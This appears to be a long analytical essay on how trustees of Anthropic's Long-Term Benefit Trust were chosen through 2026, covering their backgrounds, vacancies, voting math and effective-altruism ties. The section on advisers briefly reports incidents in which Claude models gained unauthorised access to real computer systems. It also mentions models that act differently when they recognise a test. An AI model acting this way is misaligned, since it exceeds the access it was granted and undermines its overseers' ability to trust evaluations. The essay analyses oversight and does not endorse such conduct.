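The day before the announcement, Anthropic had introduced Claude models built for American national security agencies. The trustees must have started their search well before then, but the company was now selling AI to the kind of officials Fontaine had worked with for years. Shah said Fontaine's experience would help guide Anthropic as powerful AI began to affect global security. Dario Amodei gave a more political reason. He had long believed that democracies must keep the lead in responsible AI development, and he expected Fontaine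 to strengthen the Trust's guidance on decisions that would shape "the global balance of power".

Security expertise overlaps with AI safety to some extent. In 2023 Anthropic named the theft of its models by states as the sort of danger the Trust should consider, and Fontaine, a former National Security Council official, is well placed to ask about it. Amodei's reason is more debatable, because some people who worry about AI see a race between countries as a large part of the danger. They might fear that a trustee chosen partly to help democracies stay ahead would be reluctant to back a slowdown. Fontaine's statement on joining doesn't indicate how he would vote on one.

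Fontaine's statement gives a rare look at how the trustees' duty to consult the company works. He said his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had made clear to him that Anthropic took AI's implications seriously. This means he talked to two of the executives he would help oversee before he took the post, which any sensible candidate would want to do. But he also called the Trust a way to "help Anthropic's leadership navigate critical decisions", which describes an adviser better than an overseer, and he took on an advisory role for the company.

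### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, January 2026

When Anthropic announced his appointment, Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large grantmaker. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court, led an institute for international studies at Stanford, and served under three US presidents. He was already planning to leave Carnegie that July and return to Stanford to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

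Of the four newcomers, he had the clearest record on AI policy. He had led the California working group with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research. Both roles involved governing AI systems rather than building or testing them. Still, a trustee who knows what regulators are likely to ask of an AI company can judge whether its board is prepared to meet those demands.

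Shah linked the choice of Cuéllar to the speed at which governments and institutions were adopting AI. Less than three months later, the Trust appointed Narasimhan as a director and gained its board majority. Cuéllar was then one of only three trustees. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, before completing a one-year term.

### Ben Bernanke, July 2026

The next trustee, Ben Bernanke, was much better known. Reuters reported his appointment on 9 July 2026. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the 2008 financial crisis. Before that he spent more than two decades as an academic economist, mostly at Princeton, and his research on the Great Depression and banks' role in financial crises won him a Nobel Prize in 2022.

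Daniela Amodei said that AI might have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history, and that Anthropic had a duty to understand and act on them. The subject was already awkward for the company. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, noted public concern about jobs and Dario Amodei's warning a year earlier that AI could soon replace a large share of white-collar workers. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for its share sale the month before. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Bernanke a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. A company about to sell shares to the public benefits from a trustee whom investors trust, whatever the trustees' reasons for choosing him.

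By this time Anthropic had changed how it described the Trust. When it introduced Fontaine and Cuéllar, it called the Trust a body "designed to help Anthropic achieve its public benefit mission". When it introduced Bernanke, it wrote that the Trust "works to hold Anthropic to its mission" and provides a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The stronger wording fits a body that had just gained control of most board seats. In the same announcement, Anthropic said Bernanke would also contribute to its economic research and other work. A trustee can both oversee the company and contribute to its work, but they may find it harder to judge how the company uses research they helped to shape.

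Bernanke's experience is relevant to the Trust mainly because he led a central bank, which is supposed to make decisions that politicians and markets dislike, and to keep the freedom to make them. Shah said Bernanke had led the Fed with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment", and that this was the standard the Trust looked for. He did not mention knowledge of AI as part of that standard.

### Christopher Stubbs, October 2026

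On 21 October 2026, five days before filing its prospectus, Anthropic announced that Stubbs, an experimental physicist at Harvard, had joined the Trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes his career. Stubbs belonged to a team that found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which physicists attribute to an unexplained "dark energy". In 2015 he and other members of the team won the Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics. He was also the first project scientist for what became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, and Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024.

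Stubbs is also a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Its members must often judge technical claims for officials who cannot do so themselves, and the other trustees may need similar help from him.

Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs's record of following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Shah pointed to his experience leading large scientific projects across universities, government and the national laboratories. Anthropic mentioned that Stubbs had recently written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI, since a model can give different answers to the same question. He said that he used AI tools in his research every day and that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help make AI benefit humanity in the long term.

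By then Anthropic had set up a life sciences research group and laboratory, and a week after Stubbs's appointment it extended its AI for Science programme to 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. The company's own list of *Announcements* shows no further trustee between the filing of the prospectus and 10 November 2026. The Trust therefore probably had four trustees and one empty seat at the time of the stock market listing nine days later.

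### The trustees of 2023 and 2026 compared

The table classifies each trustee by their main career or their work when they joined, because few people fit neatly into one field.

| Field | September 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Paul Christiano | Nobody |
| National security | Jason Matheny | Richard Fontaine |
| Economics | Nobody | Ben Bernanke |
| Natural science | Nobody | Christopher Stubbs |
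| Global health and other charity work | Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson | Neil Buddy Shah |
| Empty seats | None | One |

In 2023 three of the five trustees ran charities, and by late 2026 only Shah did. The Trust's four members now come from four different fields, so by a simple count it is more varied than before. The newcomers have been a think tank president, a judge, a central banker and a dean, all with years in positions of trust at established organisations. The founding trustees, apart from Matheny at RAND, mostly ran younger or smaller ones.

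The Trust lost its only AI safety specialist more than two years ago and has not replaced him. Matheny and Cuéllar, who had both worked on technology policy, have also left. Fontaine and Stubbs both know something about how the government handles new technology, but neither came to the Trust from work centred on AI.

Anthropic's own descriptions reflect this change unevenly. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, the company wrote that the trustees' experience covered global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but did not mention AI safety. Three months later, its prospectus still listed AI safety first among four intended fields of expertise, and Financial Express found it in the revised version too. Of the other three fields, Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke arguably covers public policy, and Shah covers social enterprise. No trustee clearly covers AI safety, and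 Stubbs's field is not on the list.

The prospectus is accurate because "intended" describes a goal, which the company may not have met. Anthropic could also argue that Shah has learned a great deal about AI safety from three years of reading the company's reports. But investors who read only the cover could easily assume that at least one trustee had worked in the field.

### A good governance body or an AI safety body?

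One of the ten main conclusions that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) drew from the prospectus was that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". "Continues" is fair, since the Trust's one AI researcher, Christiano, served for only about seven months after the launch.

Two of his other conclusions strengthen his complaint. He thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems help build better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the company plays down the dangers of AI in the prospectus. A board overseeing such a plan would have to decide how much of the work to hand over to models and how to check the results. Christiano knew more about these questions than the present trustees do.

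But thezvi also expects the founders to control the company for a long time, probably until after AI has transformed the world. He expects the Trust to take over only once enough of them have left. If he is right, the founders' judgement may matter more than the trustees' backgrounds in the most dangerous years. That conclusion depends on how much the Trust's present power over four of the seven directors matters, and he thinks the founders and employees could together override that power.

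When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it wrote that the Trust's composition reflected AI's likely effects on areas "from global health to international security to the basic functioning of democratic institutions". A model can also do serious harm while working as its makers intended. It might quickly put many people out of work, or help a government watch its citizens. An economist or a lawyer may have training in these problems that an alignment researcher lacks.

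Outside experts have given some support to this view, though not to the Trust's choices specifically. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, published shortly before the share sale, they observed that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Public benefit is harder to measure than profit, and people whose careers involved weighing competing public interests should be useful in judging it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit became costly. She asked whether competition, including from open Chinese models that answer almost any question, might lead companies to rethink their models' guardrails.

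Deciding whether to loosen those guardrails would require both kinds of knowledge. Fontaine could judge how a hostile state might exploit a more permissive model, and Bernanke could judge what the company would lose by keeping them. Neither could easily tell how much a particular guardrail prevents, or how quickly a determined user would get around it.

The case for breadth explains why the trustees wanted the views of a diplomat, a lawyer or an economist, but not why none of the four appointments went to a safety researcher, who would have taken only one of five seats. The trustees have not published a reason. Suitable people may be scarce, because many work for AI companies or hold shares in them. Some may have turned the post down, or the trustees may have thought other gaps were more urgent.

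A less comfortable explanation is that the appointments followed Anthropic's plans. Each new trustee's field matches something the company was doing or selling at the time: security models when Fontaine joined, government adoption when Cuéllar did, economic research with Bernanke, and science with Stubbs. Trustees must consult the company about candidates, and executives are likely to think first of people who could help with their current work. A researcher likely to object to the next model would seem less helpful. The match could also arise because the trustees followed AI's effects on the world, which naturally appear where the company is most active. The announcements fit either explanation, and four appointments are too few to choose between them.

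### What trustees need to know to choose directors

Choosing a good director depends heavily on judging whether a candidate has the character to read the board papers, ask unwelcome questions and vote against a chief executive the whole board admires. Bernanke and Stubbs have long experience of appointing people to difficult jobs and know many possible candidates, and people will usually take a call from a former Fed chair. By this standard the present trustees look stronger than those of 2023.

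Trustees without a technical background could see why Narasimhan might be a useful director. Anthropic introduced him as a physician-scientist who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Drug companies test products that could kill people, and regulators can refuse to approve them, so a director from that industry should expect evidence of safety before a launch.

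Removing a director, or deciding not to renew one, is harder. The trustees would have to conclude that the board was failing, possibly while the directors and the chief executive insisted that the company was being careful. In a dispute about money they could look at the accounts, but in one about whether a model was safe they would have to understand the tests well enough to know who was right, or at least whom to believe. The Trust's power to remove directors is therefore less useful if the trustees can't recognise a technical failure.

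The gap in the trustees' knowledge would matter less if they had filled it with the directors they chose, but the board does not obviously make up for it. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, comes from AI research. The director with the most obvious record in AI research is Dario Amodei, who was vice-president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. He is also the person the board most needs to be able to contradict.

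### Can advisers fill the gap?

Trustees could use their right to request resources to pay for an outside researcher, who would have no vote and less reason to resign over a conflict of interest. Most boards rely on outside experts in this way. Few bank directors can check their bank's risk models themselves, so they rely on auditors, consultants and regulators.

A recent case shows what such help might involve. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after Bernanke joined, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It said it was planning an independent review with METR, the successor to Christiano's testing project. A trustee reading that review would want to know whether faults in the company's set-up explained the models' behaviour, or whether the models would do the same again in ordinary use. METR's staff could explain the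 evidence. If the trustees thought to ask, the staff could also tell them which records METR had not seen.

The weak point of relying on advisers is that the trustees have to know what to ask, and people who don't know a field tend to miss the important questions. The trustees would also have to pick the adviser. AI safety researchers disagree widely about how dangerous the next models will be and what evidence would settle the question, so choosing between two respected experts could amount to choosing between two answers. If the company suggested the names, it would influence the answer too.

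As Fed chair, Bernanke had hundreds of economists advising him in their own field, with excellent data. He still mistakenly told Congress in March 2007 that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. This is a reason not to expect too much from a single alignment researcher on the Trust. Such a person would bring one school's opinions, and the other trustees might defer to them too readily.

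Stubbs may become the closest thing the Trust has to an in-house technical adviser. His interest in whether AI-assisted research can be repeated bears directly on safety testing. If a model answers differently each time, one reassuring test proves little, and a physicist would know to ask how many times the testers ran it and how often the model failed. But safety researchers also worry that a model will behave differently because it has recognised the test. Physicists don't usually face this problem, and spotting it takes experience with AI models.

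Unlike a consultant, a trustee also hears the discussion from the beginning, can raise a concern nobody asked about, and votes on replacing directors. The trustees could give the empty fifth seat to a safety researcher without asking anyone to leave. They would have to find someone who holds no stake in an AI company and is unlikely to be called away, as Christiano was, to test Anthropic's models for the government.

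## How have vacancies and elections changed who holds the votes?

The Trust had its full five trustees for only about three months. Since December 2023 it has had three or four, so few people have chosen its new trustees and the directors it elects to Anthropic's board.

### Arrivals and departures

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the Trust | Shah, Matheny, Christiano, Bahl, Robinson | 5 |
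| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Shah, Christiano, Bahl, Robinson | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Fontaine | 4 |
| 21 January 2026 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 3 |
| 9 July 2026 | Bernanke joins | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 3 |
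| 21 October 2026 | Stubbs joins | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs | 4 |

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, from around the time of the November listing, mentions "the five trustees" but names none of them, so the figure is probably the intended number of trustees.

The evidence suggests that the empty seats are ordinary vacancies and that investors have not used their supermajority to shrink the Trust, a possibility that Kingston, a professor of business ethics, raised after Cuéllar's departure. When Cuéllar left, Anthropic said the Trust would choose a successor "under its normal process", and the amended prospectus still provides for five trustees.

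One way to measure the vacancies is to count seat-months, where one seat filled for one month counts as one. From September 2023 to October 2026 there were 38 months, so five full seats would have given 38 × 5 = 190 seat-months. Using the number of trustees at the end of each month, and taking the rows of the table in order, the Trust filled:

(3 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (14 × 3) + (7 × 4) + (6 × 3) + (1 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 133

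That is 70% of the total. Counting everyone who served for any part of a month raises the share to 73%, and leaving out the later trustees' first months lowers it to 68%. The Trust had only three members in 22 of the 38 months.

The trustees have become quicker at filling seats. If each newcomer took the seat that had been empty longest, Fontaine's seat had been vacant for about 18 months and Cuéllar's for about 21, while Bernanke's had been vacant for less than six months and Stubbs's for nine.

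### Who could vote in each election

The next table lists the trustees who could have voted on each new trustee and director, based on the dates of the announcements. The trustees may have voted some weeks earlier, so the list could be wrong where a trustee left at about the same time.

| Person elected | Elected to | Announced | Trustees who could have voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Board | May 2024 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
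| Reed Hastings | Board | May 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
| Richard Fontaine | Trust | June 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trust | January 2026 | Shah, Fontaine; Bahl and Robinson uncertain |
| Chris Liddell | Board (the Trust's role is an inference) | February 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |
| Vas Narasimhan | Board | April 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |
| Ben Bernanke | Trust | July 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |
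| Christopher Stubbs | Trust | October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke |

Cuéllar's election is the hardest to reconstruct, because Anthropic announced it in the same post as the end of Bahl's and Robinson's terms without saying which came first. If Bahl and Robinson were still trustees at the vote, four people could have voted, including the two who were leaving. If their terms had already ended, Shah and Fontaine were the only voters, and either could have blocked Cuéllar, assuming the Trust decides by majority.

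Shah is the only person who could have voted in all eight elections, and Fontaine is next with five. Shah is also the only remaining trustee whom Anthropic's board chose, and The Standard still described him as chair in late October 2026. The other three current trustees all joined while he was chair. He may have opposed one of them, since the trustees don't publish their votes.

Shah's colleagues must also have kept renewing his one-year term. If his terms run from September 2023, the most recent renewal came in September 2026, when the only other trustees were Fontaine and Bernanke. Neither had been on the Trust in its first year and a half, so they would have had to judge much of his work from records and his own account. The Trust benefits from having someone who remembers why it made its early decisions, but Shah's long service also gives him influence over newer trustees, even without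 an extra vote.

By the same month-end count, the five trustees the board picked served 104 of the 133 filled seat-months, or 78%. Shah served 38 months, Bahl and Robinson 28 each, Christiano seven and Matheny three.

The share of votes held by trustees the board chose has fallen. When the trustees elected Fontaine, the board had chosen every voter. By the elections of Bernanke and Stubbs, it had chosen only one of the three voters, Shah, and his colleagues could have outvoted him. Once he leaves, Anthropic will be able to influence the choice of trustees only through consultation and its relationships with the sitting trustees.

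### How few votes decide a seat

Neither the prospectus cover nor the 2023 descriptions specify the majority needed to elect someone, so the following example assumes that more than half of the sitting trustees is enough.

If two of three sitting trustees want to elect a director whom the third opposes, the two win. The Trust now has a single Class T share, which the trustees vote as a unit, according to HeadTopics, so the third trustee can't cast a third of the Trust's votes for somebody else. According to loops, the Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until Anthropic combined them into one in September 2026, but the trustees had to act together before then too.

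With all five seats filled, two trustees would have to persuade a third. With only three filled, they could elect a new trustee who agreed with them, giving them three votes out of four, and then another, giving them four out of five. They could also let the dissenter's term run out. Two people could therefore decide the membership of the whole Trust within about a year without breaking any rule Anthropic has described. Nothing suggests that any trustees have tried this.

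A stricter rule would cause a different problem. If an election always required three votes, even with seats empty, any one trustee on a three-member Trust could block the replacement of a failing director.

OpenAI's board had also shrunk before its best-known decision. Three directors left in 2023, and by November four of the remaining six were enough to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left. A larger board might have given way too, but a small group can easily win a vote and then struggle to defend the result. Three trustees who replaced Anthropic's directors during a dispute could face similar pressure.

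### Did the vacancies slow appointments to the board?

In May 2024, TIME reported that the Trust would gain the right to fill a second of the five board seats that July and a third in November. By the end of that year the trustees had elected only Kreps. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi, the other two directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, and one seat was empty. The Trust was supposed to be able to choose three of the five directors by then, but it had chosen one of the four in office.

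Hastings joined the board in May 2025, about ten months after the Trust reportedly gained the power to elect a second director. Liddell joined in February 2026, about fifteen months after it could elect a third.

The Trust may not have chosen Liddell. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. loops inferred that his seat was one of the Trust's by working out who elected the other directors. Kingston first reached the same conclusion, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors when it announced the majority in April 2026. Based on the September 2026 charter, loops places her in a seat that common stockholders elect, but the seats may have been arranged differently before then. If she held a Trust seat in late 2024, the shortfall was smaller on paper, but the trustees would have left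 an executive they were supposed to help oversee in a seat they could have given to someone else.

Critics see the delay as a sign that the Trust is weak or unwilling to use its power. Founders and investors kept control of the board for more than a year after they were reportedly due to lose it, which did not require the trustees' agreement. Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board as promised.

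Vacancies probably contributed. From November 2024 to May 2025, the Trust had three trustees, all with demanding jobs elsewhere. They had to fill two empty seats on the Trust and, by TIME's schedule, up to two on the board. This meant finding candidates with no disqualifying conflicts, interviewing them and consulting the company about at least some of them. Five trustees could have divided this work, and would have known more people to ask.

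The appointment dates don't fit this explanation very well, though. All four directors whom the Trust seems to have elected joined when it had three trustees, and none joined in the 16 months when it had four or five. This could easily be a coincidence, since the Trust has had three members most of the time. Four appointments spread at random would all fall in those months about one time in nine. The searches also began before the announcements, so Bahl and Robinson may well have helped to find Liddell, who joined the board 23 days after their departure became public. But nothing in the record suggests that adding a trustee sped up the next board appointment.

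The trustees may have been in no hurry. They didn't have to elect a director as soon as they had the right to, and Anthropic had publicly promised only that they would elect a majority of the board within four years, which it says they did early. They may have preferred an empty seat to a poor director, or thought the existing board was working well. Good candidates may also have been hard to find, since a senior technology executive's company can easily become Anthropic's customer or competitor. Without minutes of the trustees' meetings, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees chose to wait or neglected to act.

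A shortage of trustees is an even weaker explanation for the vacancy that followed. According to Kingston, Kreps left the board on 22 May 2026, 38 days after Anthropic announced that the Trust had its majority. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His departure left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The seat was still empty on 7 October. By then the trustees had elected Bernanke to the Trust, and they announced Stubbs two weeks later. loops thought they should hurry to fill the board seat.

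The prospectus describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which includes vacant seats. On the same page, Anthropic says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. HeadTopics describes an exception. The Trust elects three directors by itself, but appointing or removing the seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

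If HeadTopics is right, the trustees can decide only three of the seven seats without anyone else's consent. loops mentions no consent requirement in the charter that applied before the listing, so for several months in 2026 the trustees apparently could have filled Kreps's seat on their own. If they left it empty until the new rules took effect, they would now need the approval of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

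## How close are the trustees to effective altruism, and does it matter?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. They started with charities for the global poor and took up the dangers of AI well before most governments did. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as a philanthropic, social and ideological movement. Some of Anthropic's early investors and staff, and several of its first trustees, came from the movement.

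GiveWell, founded in 2007, recommends charities based on how much good they do per dollar. Open Philanthropy grew partly out of GiveWell and gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences and online forum.

### Leaders, staff and grantees

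A trustee who ran one of these bodies has a much closer tie to the movement than one whose charity received its money. The table separates these two kinds of tie for the founding trustees.

| Founding trustee | Post at GiveWell, Open Philanthropy or a body that runs the movement | Money from the movement's funders to an organisation the trustee led |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Robinson | Chief of staff at Open Philanthropy; head of Effective Ventures US, then of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Open Philanthropy has been the centre's main funder |
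| Neil Buddy Shah | Managing director of GiveWell until 2022 | GiveWell grants to the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | $265,000 from Open Philanthropy to the Alignment Research Center in 2022 |
| Kanika Bahl | None known | GiveWell grants to Evidence Action, including up to $64.7 million for safe water in 2022 |
| Jason Matheny | None known | Open Philanthropy grants to RAND |

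Of the nine people who have served as trustees, only Robinson is known to have led an organisation whose purpose is to promote effective altruism itself. Shah has the next closest tie, having held a senior job at GiveWell, one of the movement's best-known institutions. However, GiveWell also advises many donors who have never called themselves effective altruists.

Christiano's tie was more personal. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, from December 2023, named him and Robinson as the trustees connected to the movement, and described Christiano as a prolific writer on its forums. His research centre also had a $1.25 million grant from the foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor. When FTX collapsed, the centre said it would return the money.

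A grant is weaker evidence of a tie. GiveWell listed Evidence Action's deworming programme among its top charities from 2013 to 2022 because it judged the pills cheap and effective, and Bahl could accept the money without sharing anyone's views on AI. RAND's case is less clear-cut. Besides the $10.5 million that Matheny could spend at his discretion, Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $15 million earlier in 2023, and in 2019 it had given $55 million to start the Georgetown centre that he founded. Open Philanthropy presumably trusts Matheny's judgement, since it has backed him twice with such large sums, but that does not make him part of its movement.

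Even so, heads of charities try not to upset their largest funders, and this funder had close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Luke Muehlhauser, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

### Anthropic's own ties

Open Philanthropy's own disclosures are the best evidence of how small this circle was. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked. It said on its grant page that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and had co-founded GiveWell, lived in the same house as both men. Both also advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Six years later, a board that included both Amodeis chose Christiano as a trustee. Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic.

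Anthropic's early money came from similar places. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded research on existential risk for years, led its first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX bought a stake of roughly 8%, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* dates to 2021. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024, most of it for a reported $884 million, so Bankman-Fried's investment gives nobody in the movement influence over Anthropic today. Moskovitz no longer owns his stake. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, he and Tuna moved it to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

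Some of Anthropic's leaders held effective altruist ideas before they had much money. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls a car ride with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. Amodei later signed the Giving What We Can pledge to give away at least a tenth of his income, as did Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character. Transformer also reports that about 30 Anthropic employees attended an effective altruism conference. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is both familiar with the movement and connected to it.

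Transformer notes that the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, which she thought somewhat outdated. She may have meant it, since many people keep a movement's habits and drop its name. But the name had also become a political and reputational liability. Bankman-Fried was serving 25 years for fraud, and politicians such as Ted Cruz were treating links to the movement's funders as evidence of a plot to control AI. A company that wanted government customers had good reason to avoid the label, so her statement is weak evidence of how close the company and the movement still are.

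### Allies of the mission or friends of the management?

The favourable view of these ties is that they help trustees serve the Trust's purpose. A trustee has to notice when the company is wrongly putting profit ahead of safety, and people who worried about AI before there was money in it seem likely to notice. Robinson and Christiano already believed that a model could be dangerous, and few groups had spent as long as theirs thinking about what the company's public benefit purpose might involve.

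OpenAI offers some evidence that effective altruists will remove a chief executive. TheWrap pointed out that some of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had ties to the movement. Anthropic's trustees might one day have to arrange a similar dismissal. But Altman did not belong to those directors' circle, while Dario Amodei had shared a house with one of the first trustees and had known some of the movement's leading figures for years. Dismissing him would have been harder for those trustees, and the events at OpenAI don't show whether they could have done it.

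The movement's record of scrutinizing its own allies is less encouraging. TIME reported in March 2023 that several of its leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX failed and went on accepting his help. Robinson, though, took over Effective Ventures US after the collapse and was running it when the Effective Ventures charities agreed to pay $26.8 million to FTX's estate, so he had seen the consequences of trusting a donor too much more closely than most people had.

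Shared assumptions could matter as much as friendship. Anthropic was founded on the belief that a company worried about AI should build it anyway. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a profile from July 2023, explained that the company thought leading on safety required building cutting-edge models. A trustee who accepts this will ask whether a particular launch is careful enough, but may never ask whether Anthropic should be in the race to build AI at all. Effective altruists disagree about that, and some think Anthropic has made the race worse. A board looking for trustees it could work with would be unlikely to pick one of these critics.

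The personal ties seem a better reason for concern than the beliefs. Someone can take AI risk seriously without having lived with the chief executive or worked for his brother-in-law. Ben Bernanke, for example, has held no known post in effective altruism, but Kingston notes that he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

### The charities that own a piece of the share price

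The larger link now runs from Anthropic to charities, because the company, its founders and its staff have promised them a very large number of shares. The value of those promises rises and falls with the share price.

The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Fortune (2026) covered the pledge in January, when Dario Amodei wrote that "wealthy individuals have an obligation to help solve this problem", meaning the inequality that AI may cause. At the time, Forbes estimated each co-founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, which made the seven pledges worth about $21 billion. Financial Express lists roughly 1.7 billion shares for the co-founders, which were worth $141 billion at the offering price of $83. The pledged 80% was therefore worth about $113 billion, close to KSL's figure of $112 billion. The pledges had grown about fivefold in value in ten months, mostly because investors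 valued the company more highly.

Employees pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches their pledges. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the match at three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. About half of employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

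The newest promise is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced eight days before the prospectus. It received 5% of the company's shares, nearly 850 million. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The first threshold is about $124.50 a share.

| Promise | Approximate value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients |
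|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% | $112 billion | The co-founders |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | The employees |
| Company match | $46 billion | The employees whose gifts it matches |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic |

TechCrunch estimated $23 billion at a price of about $95, and the second figure is that estimate recalculated at the offering price. It is the least certain of the four because it depends on staff keeping their word.

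The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace in *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund need not give anything away and that Anthropic could even take the money back. A charitable foundation, by contrast, must pay out about 5% of its assets each year.

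### Could a trustee's charity gain?

It is easy to see how Anthropic money could reach a trustee's organisation through these pledges, but no public record shows that it has.

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the staff money would go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* made a similar forecast in August. GiveWell is an obvious choice for donors who care about global health, and it has already funded both Evidence Action and Shah's Clinton Health Access Initiative. In July, Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Some of that funding will come from AI shares.

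We can only infer whether any of this will reach Shah's organisation, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and whether the prospect affects him. To estimate roughly how large the incentive could be, suppose the charity eventually received a thousandth of the employees' pledges and the company's match, which would be worth $66 million at the offering price. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety's sake and its shares fell by 10%, the charity would lose $6.6 million. Shah himself would lose nothing, and an organisation that size would survive.

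But a trustee who has spent his career on global health may care more about the charity's $6.6 million than he would about a bonus. GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. If the lost money would have done that much good, the delay would have led to about 1,300 deaths. A 10% fall in the share price would remove about $25 billion from charity across the four promises in the table, assuming the promises don't overlap. The trustees own no shares, but they may still care about the price, especially if they belong to a movement that trains people to count lives saved per dollar.

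The same habit of counting can favour caution. Someone who thinks AI might kill billions of people would accept a large loss to charity for a small reduction in that risk, and many effective altruists reason this way. Whether this reasoning supports a particular delay depends on how likely the trustee thinks a catastrophe is and how much the delay would help. Both are hard to estimate, and everyone concerned has a reason to hope the delay is unnecessary.

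Timing adds to the pull because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL. Charities will therefore learn what the pledges are worth only after the trustees have overseen several months of decisions.

The Public Benefit Fund could create a sharper conflict, because Anthropic controls it. If the fund made a grant to an organisation that a trustee led, Anthropic would be paying the employer of someone whose vote its directors depend on. The Business Times reports that the fund's shares can't be used for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic could also ban gifts to any organisation a trustee runs, which would barely limit the fund, since thousands of other charities would remain.

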